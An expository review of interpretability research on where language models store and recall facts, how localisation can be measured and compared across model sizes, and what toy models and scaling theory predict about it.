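# Whether factual knowledge becomes more localised in larger language models

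## What it means for a fact to be localised in a language model

Large language models are neural networks that learn many facts while being trained to predict the next word of a text. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", such a model will usually continue with "Seattle". Training stores these facts somewhere in the model's millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and researchers have tried to find out where. A fact is localised, or concentrated, when its storage or recall depends on few of the model's components, and distributed when it depends on many, each contributing a little.

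The answer affects how researchers interpret and correct large models. Researchers developed many interpretation methods on small models, by switching off a component and watching one ability disappear. Those methods work badly if large models have several routes to the same answer. Correcting a false or outdated fact by changing a few weights may also overwrite one route to it and leave another intact.

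### One fact on its way through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Space Needle" becomes "Space", "Need" and "le". It then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI, has 117 million parameters and 12 layers. GPT-2 XL, a larger version, has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers.

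Each layer adds something to the vector at each position and leaves the rest in place:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ the contribution of the MLP block. The running sum is the residual stream. Attention consists of several parallel attention heads, each of which copies information, in transformed form, only from earlier token positions to later ones. The MLP block (also called the feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. It consists of two weight matrices with a hidden layer between them, whose units are the neurons counted in later sections.

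After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position, here the token "downtown", to compute one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. "Seattle" gets the highest score although the prompt does not contain the word, so some of the model's components must have added it.

The Space Needle example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Here the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is "is in downtown" and the object is Seattle. Most research on recall uses this format, and much of it uses the paper's collection of such facts, CounterFact. The format suits facts with a one-word answer, and knowledge that takes a paragraph to state is largely missing from this research.

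### The usual account of recall

The account starts from the MLP blocks, which hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each neuron works as a small memory with a key and a value. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP block with input $x$ computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

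The key $k_i$ detects a pattern in the input $x$, and the coefficient $f(x \cdot k_i)$ is larger when the input matches that pattern more closely. The neuron multiplies the value vector $v_i$ by this coefficient and adds the result to the residual stream, which raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others.

To test the idea, they sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer and showed human annotators the 25 training passages that most activated each one. The annotators found a recognisable pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in "substitutes", and in the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows. These patterns are not yet facts, but Meng and others later extended the idea to triples. Even this first study gives little support to the view that each answer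 comes from a single memory. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how the pieces work together. It studies GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly. The process it describes begins at the last token of the subject, "le" in the running example. Since information only moves from earlier positions to later ones, nothing about the relation can reach this position. The model therefore has to retrieve whatever information it has about the Space Needle before the question is complete.

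Geva and colleagues observed this loading, which they call enrichment, by converting the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. For the subject "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". By the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words that appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP blocks to zero reduced that share by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

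Next, information about the relation travels to the final position. Experiments tested this by blocking the final position from receiving information from chosen tokens, over a window of several layers at a time. Blocking the tokens outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 per cent, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the relation lowered the probability at earlier layers than blocking the subject did, so the relation arrives before the subject.

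In the last step, extraction, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to select the matching attribute from the enriched subject vector and copy it to the end of the prompt. For 68.2 per cent of GPT-2's prompts, the eventual answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's contribution, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP blocks. The heads are selecting the answer, because it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject vector itself. Some of the knowledge also seems to be stored in the heads. In 30.2 per cent of GPT-2's extraction events, a head's own weights contained the mapping from subject to answer, and these mappings were spread across 150 heads. All of these findings depend on translating internal vectors into vocabulary tokens, which is only an approximation, and a rougher one in early layers.

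Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, gave a more complicated account of the last step. The residual stream is a sum, and the step from it to the logits is close to linear, so one can calculate how much each component adds to the logit of the right answer. They did this for Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion parameters) on 106 hand-written prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads, called subject heads, use the subject, here the Colosseum, and raise the logits of both "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads use "country of" and raise the logits of "Italy", "Spain" and many other countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP blocks at the final position raise the logits of countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest logit because it is the token that all of these components raise.

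Across the prompts, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the answer's logit, relation heads 24, mixed heads 27 and MLP blocks 30, excluding several components that work against the answer. Most of these mechanisms could not produce the answer alone, so the additive account differs from redundancy, in which a model has several routes that would each suffice. Both are forms of distribution, but removing one mechanism should weaken the answer under the additive account and may change nothing under redundancy.

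The account is not universal either. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that in GPT-2 small two attention heads mainly carry the country's name to the final position, where a late MLP block maps "France" to "Paris". They report the same mechanism in models up to Llama-2 7B. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP blocks matter most in GPT-type models, but attention matters more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Comparing a small GPT model with a large Qwen model would therefore confound the effects of size and design.

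### Storage, recall and editability

The location of a fact in a language model can mean where it is stored, where it is recalled or where it can be edited. The fact is stored in the weights, which are the same for every prompt. It is recalled by the computations that produce it for a given prompt. It can be edited at the weights an engineer can change to make the model give a different answer. Much early work assumed that these three locations coincide.

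Meng and colleagues tested recall and storage separately. They studied recall by causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a prompt and then restores single internal states to see which ones bring back the right answer. This pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the subject's last token. To test whether such blocks can also store facts, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites one MLP matrix so that, for example, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. The edits worked. But they conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact equally well, and if so, a successful edit shows only that a layer can store a fact, not that it did so before the edit.

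In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each of them at a range of layers. ROME achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the possible gain in the new answer's probability at every layer they tried except the last. At most layers, the tracing result for a fact had almost no correlation with the success of the edit. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) suggest one explanation, which is that the subject's vector has to pass through several transformations and an edit succeeds by interfering with any one of them, whether or not the fact is stored there.

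Recall can also be much more localised than storage. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that respond consistently to one person or place. They found one for Barack Obama in an early layer of Qwen2.5-7B. When they reversed and tripled its output, their measure of how well the model recalls facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the same measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. One neuron is unlikely to store Obama's wife, birthplace and career, so Yona and colleagues' description of such neurons as access points fits better. The model can reach many facts through one neuron, and the facts themselves may be stored anywhere downstream of it.

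A more basic objection is that these methods may not find facts at all. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, point out that a model that had learned that Canada's capital is Rome should also complete the reverse statement, that Rome is the capital of Canada. ROME's edits failed this test, and also failed when synonyms replaced words in the prompt. The same search that assigns facts to a handful of neurons also assigned the difference between "this" and "these" to two neurons in BERT, an older language model. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks hold "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. Whether or not that conclusion is right, an experiment with a single wording locates the link between that wording and its answer, and separate evidence is needed to show that it has located anything more general.

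### Layers, heads and neurons

A claim of localisation also needs to specify a unit, such as layers or neurons. The same fact can be localised by layer and distributed by neuron, if a single MLP block supplies it through hundreds of neurons. The reverse is also possible. Hochman and colleagues looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process the subject before the model can give the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the average path through these layers had about six steps, counting the initial embedding. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, it had about eight. Recall is therefore distributed by layer in both models, but the experiment cannot determine how many neurons are involved within each layer.

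"Few" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a small number or a small share. The two heads that Lv and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small make up 1.4 per cent of its 144 attention heads. If recall in Pythia-6.9B needed ten of its 1,024 heads, it would involve five times as many heads but a smaller share of them, just under 1 per cent. Recall would then be more distributed in the larger model when measured by count, but more localised when measured by share.

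Finally, a single fact may not be located where facts are on average. Many published maps average over hundreds or thousands of facts, and the average can peak clearly in the middle layers while individual facts lie elsewhere. Hase and colleagues found this in GPT-J, where tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the layers 4 to 9 that editing methods usually target. Each fact could be sharply localised even though the facts together cover most of the model. Conversely, all recall may depend on one component. When Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, switched off all the attention heads in the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on several hundred facts fell by 97.2 per cent. This dependence is extremely concentrated, but those heads are very unlikely to store all the facts. More likely, every prompt has to pass through them, so damaging them would harm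 much more than factual recall.

### Two expectations about scale

Larger models might be expected to have room for dedicated parts. A small model has few neurons and must use each for many purposes, so its representations overlap (researchers call this superposition). Having more neurons should reduce the need for each to serve several purposes, and a well-known person or city might then get its own neuron, like the Obama neuron. By suppressing neurons, Yona and colleagues confirmed entity-specific effects for 131 of the 200 well-known entities they tested in Qwen2.5-7B, though the effects were weaker in the six other models they examined.

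Larger models also learn more, which weakens this argument. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports, from tests on scholarly references, that recall improves with parameter count and with how often a topic appears in the training data, and that larger models gain mainly by recalling rarer items. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that a fully trained transformer can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. If models fill their capacity as they grow, the room for each fact need not increase. Common facts might still get dedicated parts of the model while rare facts share theirs.

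The rival view is that larger models spread and duplicate the work of recalling a fact. Venkatesh describes this as the standard assumption in the field, and Hochman and colleagues give evidence of duplication. For 80.1 per cent of the facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7 per cent in Qwen3 8B, they found a second set of layers that could also produce the answer, usually deeper and longer than the first. They add that the model may never use this second set in normal operation.

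Both bodies of evidence come from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they show that dedicated neurons and duplicate routes can exist at about the same size, but not which of them grows with size. Chughtai and colleagues made a small comparison within one family. In Pythia-2.8B, the relation heads raised the scores of all sports or all countries about equally, but in Pythia-6.9B some of them raised the right answer's score more than the others, because information about the subject had already moved to the relation's tokens. They took this as a sign that larger models use more sophisticated circuits. Venkatesh compares Pythia with Qwen2.5 and argues that the design of the attention heads predicts concentration better than the number of parameters does. The two families also differ in their training data, so his comparison cannot isolate the effect of attention design.

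## How to compare localisation across models of different depth and width

"More localised" has a definite meaning only once a researcher has chosen a unit to count, a total to divide the count by, and a set of facts to test. These choices matter most when the models differ in size. A 48-layer model usually has more and wider heads than a 12-layer one, and it can recall more facts. Some common experimental settings also bias the result in one direction as models grow, regardless of what happens inside them.

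### Units and totals

Components that share a name can differ greatly in size across models. A layer has about 31 million parameters on average in GPT-2 XL and fewer than 10 million in GPT-2 small. Attention heads also vary. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), each head outputs 32 numbers in a model with 51 million parameters and 64 in one with 124 million.

Newer designs make it less clear what counts as one component. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads but only four sets of key and value matrices, which determine what the heads match against and what they copy. Seven heads share each set, and Venkatesh notes that ablating one set disrupts all of them. In Pythia every head has its own matrices, so ablating one set is a smaller intervention.

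Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP block with many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) applies causal tracing first to whole blocks and then to single experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a single expert accounted for 51.4 per cent of the average recovery from the best block. In Mixtral-8x7B, the expert picked by the same procedure helped less than the other active expert in its layer, and only the pair together stood out. Both models localise this part of recall to a layer, but only Qwen3 localises much of it to one expert. The share of the model that one expert represents also depends on whether the total includes all experts or only those in use. Qwen3 has 6,144 experts and uses 384 for each token, so one expert is 0.02 per cent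 of all its experts, or 0.26 per cent of those used for a token.

Counts and shares can diverge even within one model family. Xu counted the heads that attend to a repeated pattern clearly more than chance would predict. From Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, their number nearly tripled, from about 26 to about 71, but their share of all heads barely changed, from 18.1 to 18.5 per cent. Across three models from different families, each with about a billion active parameters, the share ranged from 4.7 to 27.3 per cent. These heads have no special connection with facts, but counts and shares could easily diverge in the same way in a study of factual recall.

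### Measures of concentration

Suppose that an experiment assigns each of a model's $N$ components an effect $e_i$ of zero or more, and let $p_i = e_i / \sum_j e_j$ be that component's fraction of the total. The simplest measure ranks the components by effect and counts how many it takes to reach 80 per cent:

$$K_{80} = \min\{k : p_{[1]} + p_{[2]} + \dots + p_{[k]} \ge 0.8\}$$

where $p_{[1]}$ is the largest fraction. Dividing $K_{80}$ by $N$ turns the count into a share.

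The participation ratio is a count that needs no threshold:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i e_i\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}$$

It equals 1 if one component has the whole effect and $N$ if all $N$ components have equal effects. It too becomes a share when divided by $N$.

Normalised entropy runs from 0, when one component has everything, to 1, when all are equal:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln N}$$

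The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, runs the other way. It is 0 for equal effects and approaches 1 as one component takes over. With the fractions sorted from smallest to largest,

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_{(k)}\,\frac{N-k+\tfrac{1}{2}}{N}$$

None of these measures depends on where the components are. For layers, one can also look for the shortest unbroken run that holds half the effect, and express its length as a fraction of the model's depth:

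$$W_{50} = \min\left\{\frac{b-a+1}{N} : p_a + \dots + p_b \ge 0.5\right\}$$

An invented example shows how the measures behave. In a 12-layer model, layers 3 to 6 each supply 20 per cent of the effect and the other eight layers 2.5 per cent each. In a 48-layer model, layers 9 to 16 each supply 10 per cent and the other forty 0.5 per cent each. The last two columns of the table show two ways of extending the 12-layer model to 48 layers. The first adds 36 layers at the end that do nothing. The second splits each original layer into four that each supply a quarter of its effect.

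| Measure | 12 layers | 48 layers | 12 layers plus 36 idle | 12 layers, each split in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers needed for 80% ($K_{80}$) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| The same as a share | 33% | 17% | 8% | 33% |
| Participation ratio | 6.1 | 12.3 | 6.1 | 24.2 |
| The same as a share | 51% | 26% | 13% | 51% |
| Normalised entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
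| Depth holding half the effect ($W_{50}$) | 25% | 10% | 6% | 21% |

The 48-layer model needs eight layers where the small model needs four, so it is less localised by count. But those eight layers are a smaller share of its depth, so it is more localised by share, and the entropy, the Gini coefficient and the span of depth give the same result. Both descriptions are correct, but the count is more useful for planning to inspect every relevant layer by hand, and the share for estimating how much of the model an edit could leave alone.

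The artificial columns correspond to two tests that Hurley and Rickard (2008) proposed in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*. They argue that a good measure should show more concentration when idle components are added, and no change when every component is duplicated. Of the fifteen measures they compared, only the Gini coefficient passed these two tests and four others. That makes it a sensible choice for models of different depth, but a rise in it may only mean that a model has more idle layers. In the third column it rises from 0.47 to 0.87 although the same four layers do the same work. Normalised entropy has a different weakness, since it rises from 0.82 to 0.88 when the layers are merely split.

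The 80 per cent threshold is also arbitrary. At 90 per cent, the two invented models need 8 and 28 layers, or 67 and 58 per cent of their depth, and most of the difference in share disappears. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) suggests looking at the whole trade-off between the size of a circuit and the performance it recovers, to avoid relying on one cut-off. The span of depth also depends on where the strong layers are. If the eight strong layers of the large model formed two groups, at layers 13 to 16 and 33 to 36, its span would rise from 10 to 44 per cent, while every other figure in its column would stay the same.

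Xu uses the name "participation ratio" for a different quantity, the exponential of the unnormalised entropy. On the invented profiles, its values would be 7.6 and 18.2, whereas the formula above gives 6.1 and 12.3.

The result also depends on whether a study measures localisation before or after averaging over facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* covers models with 16 to 48 layers. For each model, it averages tracing effects over 100 facts and then calculates a Gini coefficient across layers. Since facts can lie in different layers, the averaged profile may be much flatter than the profile of a typical fact. Calculating the coefficient for each fact and then averaging the coefficients avoids this.

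### Removing components or restoring them

The effects depend on the intervention. Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, and restoring it in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with three components, A, B and C, where only C feeds the output. If C needs both A and B, restoring either one alone has no effect, so restoring components one at a time identifies only C. If either A or B is enough for C, ablating either one alone has no effect, so ablating components one at a time identifies only C.

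The second case matters when comparing model sizes because, if larger models contain more duplicate routes, ablating one component at a time will miss the duplicates and make redundancy look like concentration. Venkatesh's head count reduces this problem by removing heads cumulatively, in greedy order, until accuracy has fallen by 80 per cent. The count includes backups, but it can also include heads that matter only because the model is already badly damaged.

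Different measures of localisation can give very different results for the same model. In Pythia-160M, Venkatesh had to remove 135 of the 144 heads to do 80 per cent damage to factual recall. *Beyond Patching* (2026) looked in the same model for heads whose ablation affects only one kind of task, and assigned factual recall to a single head in layer 9. The findings are compatible, because recall can depend on many heads even if only one of them is specific to facts. But the two studies measure different things, so comparing a number from one with a number from the other would not show whether one model is more localised than another.

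### The number of layers restored at once

Restoring a single MLP block usually changes little, which Meng and colleagues took as a sign that the decisive information builds up over several layers. They therefore restored ten neighbouring blocks of GPT-2 XL at once and assigned the effect to a layer near the middle of the window. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) also used a ten-layer window for GPT-J. This window covers 21 per cent of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and 36 per cent of GPT-J's 28.

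A fixed window makes the deeper model look more localised when $K_{80}$ is expressed as a share of layers. Suppose a fact depends on exactly one middle layer in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Ten windows contain that layer, and each shows the full effect, so $K_{80}$ is eight in both models, although the true count is one. Eight layers are 17 per cent of the layers in GPT-2 XL and 29 per cent of those in GPT-J.

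Hase and colleagues called a fact concentrated if, apart from the layer with the largest effect, no more than three layers reached half of that effect. In GPT-J, 74 of 652 facts qualified. However, they used windows of five layers, so a fact that depended on a single middle layer would show a full effect at four other positions and would not count as concentrated. The rule is also stricter for deeper models, because three layers are a smaller share of the total.

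Restoring a window of layers can exaggerate a peak as well as widen it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL one at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring blocks, and compared these sums with the effect of restoring the same blocks together. The peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. One possible reason is that a restored window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between its layers. Another is that several layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone. In the second case the effect is real, but it belongs to the group of layers and not to the one at its centre.

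Scaling the window to the model's depth removes the first bias, since ten of 48 layers is about the same fraction as six of 28. But it also means restoring fewer blocks in the shallower model, which weakens the effects there. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and widening the window only if the single-layer effects are too small to measure.

### The kind and strength of corruption

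Causal tracing usually adds random noise to the subject's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input. The same amount of noise does more damage in a model with smaller embeddings, so the amount has to change between models. For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues set it to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. They chose new values for GPT-J (0.025) and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX (0.03). With much weaker noise, the clean and corrupted runs differed too little to trace anything.

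Later work also sets the noise at three times the standard deviation but calculates the standard deviation differently. Meng and colleagues used a body of text, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* used the subjects in its dataset, and Lu and colleagues used the whole embedding matrix. For GPT-J, Hase and colleagues cite Meng and colleagues for the method but report noise of 0.094, nearly four times Meng and colleagues' value. A safer check is to report how far the corruption lowered the probability of the right answer in each model.

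Instead of adding noise, researchers can replace the subject with another one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the barely visible peak under replacement. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that did not occur in training. In a separate task about names, attention heads that normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name put 0.26 on it under noise and 0.21 on a wrong name. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the more concentrated result.

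Replacing the subject with another avoids having to scale noise to each model, but it detects only the components that treat the two subjects differently. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a prompt about which country each leads. A component that promotes country names in general does the same in both runs, so the experiment will not detect it.

### Probabilities, logits and normalised effects

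Because of the softmax, the same change in a logit can have very different effects on the probability, depending on the starting probability. Adding 2 to the logit of the right answer raises its probability from 0.2 to 1.5 per cent in one case, and from 27 to 73 per cent in another.

Measuring effects in probability rather than logits can change how concentrated they appear. Suppose three components raise the right answer's logit by 1, 2 and 4. The strongest supplies 57 per cent of the total in logits. In probability, it supplies 86 per cent from a corrupted baseline of 0.2 per cent, but 63 per cent from a baseline of 8.5 per cent. Measured in probability, the same components therefore look more localised under stronger corruption, or in a model where the right answer retains less probability under noise.

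Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of scale also changes how effects compare across tokens. Under replacement, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured in probabilities, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit differences. Probabilities can also hide components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already reduced that answer's probability to 3 per cent, no component can lower it by more than three percentage points. The measures of concentration above assume that no effect is negative, and there is no agreed way to handle effects that are. Setting them to zero treats active components as inactive, while taking absolute values treats harmful components as helpful.

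Both methodological papers prefer the logit difference, meaning the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Components that raise both logits equally don't affect it. However, an intervention that breaks the model may lower the wrong answer's logit, which increases the difference and can look like a recovery. To guard against this, *Test, then Route* (2026) counts an answer as changed only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30 per cent of the probability.

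Raw effects are hard to compare across models because corruption opens a different gap in each. Hase and colleagues, like several later studies, divide by the gap:

$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In Meng and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 XL, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.5 per cent in the corrupted one. Restoring the best window of MLP blocks raised the corrupted figure to 15.0 per cent, a gain of 6.5 percentage points, or about 35 per cent of the gap between the two runs. Hase and colleagues show a prompt about the Space Needle with clean and corrupted probabilities of 92.3 and 0.1 per cent, where the same gain would be only 7 per cent of the gap. *Test, then Route* also calculates the fraction of the gap recovered, but uses logit differences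 instead of probabilities.

For a single fact, normalising divides every effect by the same number, so it changes the height of the profile but not its concentration. Normalising matters when a study averages over facts, because raw averages give the most weight to facts with large gaps. The ratio is unstable when the gap is small, so Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, left out facts whose clean probability was below 10 per cent when they compared models at equal confidence. A small model probably has more low-probability facts than a large one, so this rule may discard more of its facts.

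### Choosing the facts

Researchers can trace factual recall only on prompts that a model completes correctly, and larger models complete more of them correctly. If each model is tested on everything it gets right, the larger model's test set will include harder prompts. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) suggests that an earlier comparison of GPT-2 with Pythia-6.9B had this problem. The prompts that GPT-2 got right probably included more that it could complete without recalling a fact, so part of the apparent difference between the models came from the prompts.

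The alternative is to use only the facts that every model can recall, which in practice means the facts that the smallest one can recall. In Venkatesh's tests, the three Pythia models recalled 91, 265 and 357 facts, from smallest to largest, and had 84 in common. The comparison therefore covered less than a quarter of the facts the largest model recalled, and these were the easiest ones.

The two choices give opposite impressions of the same models. On each model's own facts, the number of heads whose removal did 80 per cent damage fell from 135 in Pythia-160M to 36 in Pythia-1.4B and 4 in Pythia-6.9B. On the shared facts, it fell from 135 to 50, then rose to 93. As a percentage of all heads, the number for the shared facts still fell at each step, from 94 per cent to 13 and then 9, because the largest model has 1,024 heads.

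Venkatesh attributes the discrepancy to the difficulty of the facts. His use of accuracy to measure damage may also have contributed. Accuracy changes only when a different answer overtakes the right one, and a small disturbance can cause this if the right answer has only a narrow lead. A large model's own set contains many such facts, while in the shared set its lead is probably wide. The measured damage on either set could therefore change with model size even if the number of heads involved in recall stayed the same.

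Matching facts by the model's confidence partly solves this problem. Park and Jo used this method to compare ordinary language models with masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in a text instead of always predicting the next word. In all four of their main models, the tracing peak was higher for the third of facts with the highest clean probability than for the lowest third. In Llama-3-8B, the peak restored 85.9 per cent of the gap for the highest third and 72.6 per cent for the lowest. Higher confidence alone can therefore make recall look more localised. When they compared models within bands of similar clean probability, the peak in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, was still only 18 to 57 per cent of Llama's. They concluded that LLaDA's recall is more distributed, although a low peak is only indirect evidence of this.

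The same procedure would suit a comparison across model sizes, except that Park and Jo kept only the facts each model answered correctly, so a band could contain different facts for different models. The smallest band held only 32 facts. Requiring the same facts and matched confidence across models would leave even fewer, because a large model is often highly confident on facts where a small model has low confidence.

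### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

- The model family, including training data and attention design, so that only size varies.
- The unit, with every result given both as a count and as a share of a stated total.
- The intervention: ablation or restoration, one component at a time or cumulatively, with any window covering the same fraction of each model's depth.
- The damage that the corruption does, measured by the drop in the right answer and not by the amount of noise.
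- The scale of the effects, preferably logit differences normalised for each fact before averaging.
- The facts and the confidence with which each model knows them, with results on each model's own facts reported separately.

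## What theory and small trained models predict about scale

Existing models are hard to compare fairly, partly because nobody knows exactly what each has learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models on data they generate themselves. They then know every fact in the data and can vary one dimension of the model at a time. These experiments, and the theories behind them, give conflicting predictions about whether a fact should depend on fewer components as a model grows.

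### Features that share neurons

The idea that larger models have more specialised parts rests on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is about Seattle". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks. One network had to pass five features through two hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features were often active together, the network kept only the two most important and gave each its own unit. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

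The five features can be labelled A to E in order around the pentagon, with A lying along the first unit and the other four using both units. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the combined activity points in that feature's direction. If only A is active, A reads 1, its neighbours B and E read 0.31, and C and D read −0.81. A threshold just above 0.31 removes the false readings. But if A and C are active together, each reads only 0.19, while B, which is absent, reads 0.62. The arrangement therefore works only if features rarely occur together, which is true of most facts.

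In the toy model of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), feature directions need not overlap as long as the network represents no more features than it has dimensions. With five units, for example, each of five features could have its own. But a wider network may use its extra units for features it previously dropped. Ten units representing 25 features are as crowded as two units representing five. Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear with scale, involve a constant fraction of features or increase.

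The number of features almost certainly grows with size in real models. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) tested 23 models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. Scores on questions requiring memorised facts rose about twice as steeply with the logarithm of model size as scores for grammar, vocabulary and sentence meaning.

Interference can still decrease as features multiply. *Predictable Confabulations* cites evidence from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that, in four families of language models, the squared overlap between two representation vectors is roughly proportional to one over the model's width. A model four times as wide would therefore have about half the overlap between a typical pair. Recall could then become more accurate without any feature getting its own neuron. Even features that do not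 overlap can each be spread across many neurons, so eliminating superposition would not guarantee that features are localised to individual neurons.

### Single-feature neurons in toy models

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, kept the number of features fixed at 512 and varied the width of a network's single hidden layer from 16 neurons to more than 512. Each feature was active one time in 64. They compressed the inputs to 64 numbers with a fixed random projection, and the network had to recover the original 512 values. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of its total response when they presented the features one at a time.

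The number of single-feature neurons rose with width, but their fraction of the layer peaked when there was about one neuron per feature and then fell. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would have raised the fraction in the widest networks, so the fall may partly reflect when training stopped. This fraction is different from the share of the layer that one feature uses. A feature with a single neuron uses 0.2 per cent of a layer of 512 neurons and 0.1 per cent of a layer of 1,024, regardless of how many other neurons are specialised.

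In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 features had exactly one single-feature neuron and five had two. For those five, the two neurons together separated signals that were probably real from signals that were probably interference. Having more neurons per feature therefore need not mean redundancy.

Width alone did not determine how many single-feature neurons formed. Networks of the same width trained at different learning rates reached the same loss (the error that training minimises) with very different numbers of these neurons. If language models behave the same way, a difference between one small and one large model could come from their training settings rather than their size. Feature frequency also mattered. When some features were much rarer than others, new single-feature neurons kept appearing after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, probably because the network was still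 learning the rarest features.

The experiment supports the prediction that more neurons allow more specialisation, but only for a fixed list of 512 features. Language models have some very specific neurons, such as the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, but their training text contains far more features than any model has neurons.

### More items or finer ones

The quantisation model of scaling assumes that there is always more to learn. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units called quanta. One quantum might retrieve a single fact. Networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and the $k$-th most useful one helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If every quantum takes the same number of parameters $C$, a network with $N$ parameters learns about the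 first $N/C$ of them, and its loss approaches the minimum $L_\infty$ as

$$L(N) - L_\infty \propto (N/C)^{-\alpha}$$

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 across six sizes of Pythia. At that value, doubling the parameters doubles the number of quanta but lowers the remaining loss by only about 6 per cent, because the added quanta are rarely used.

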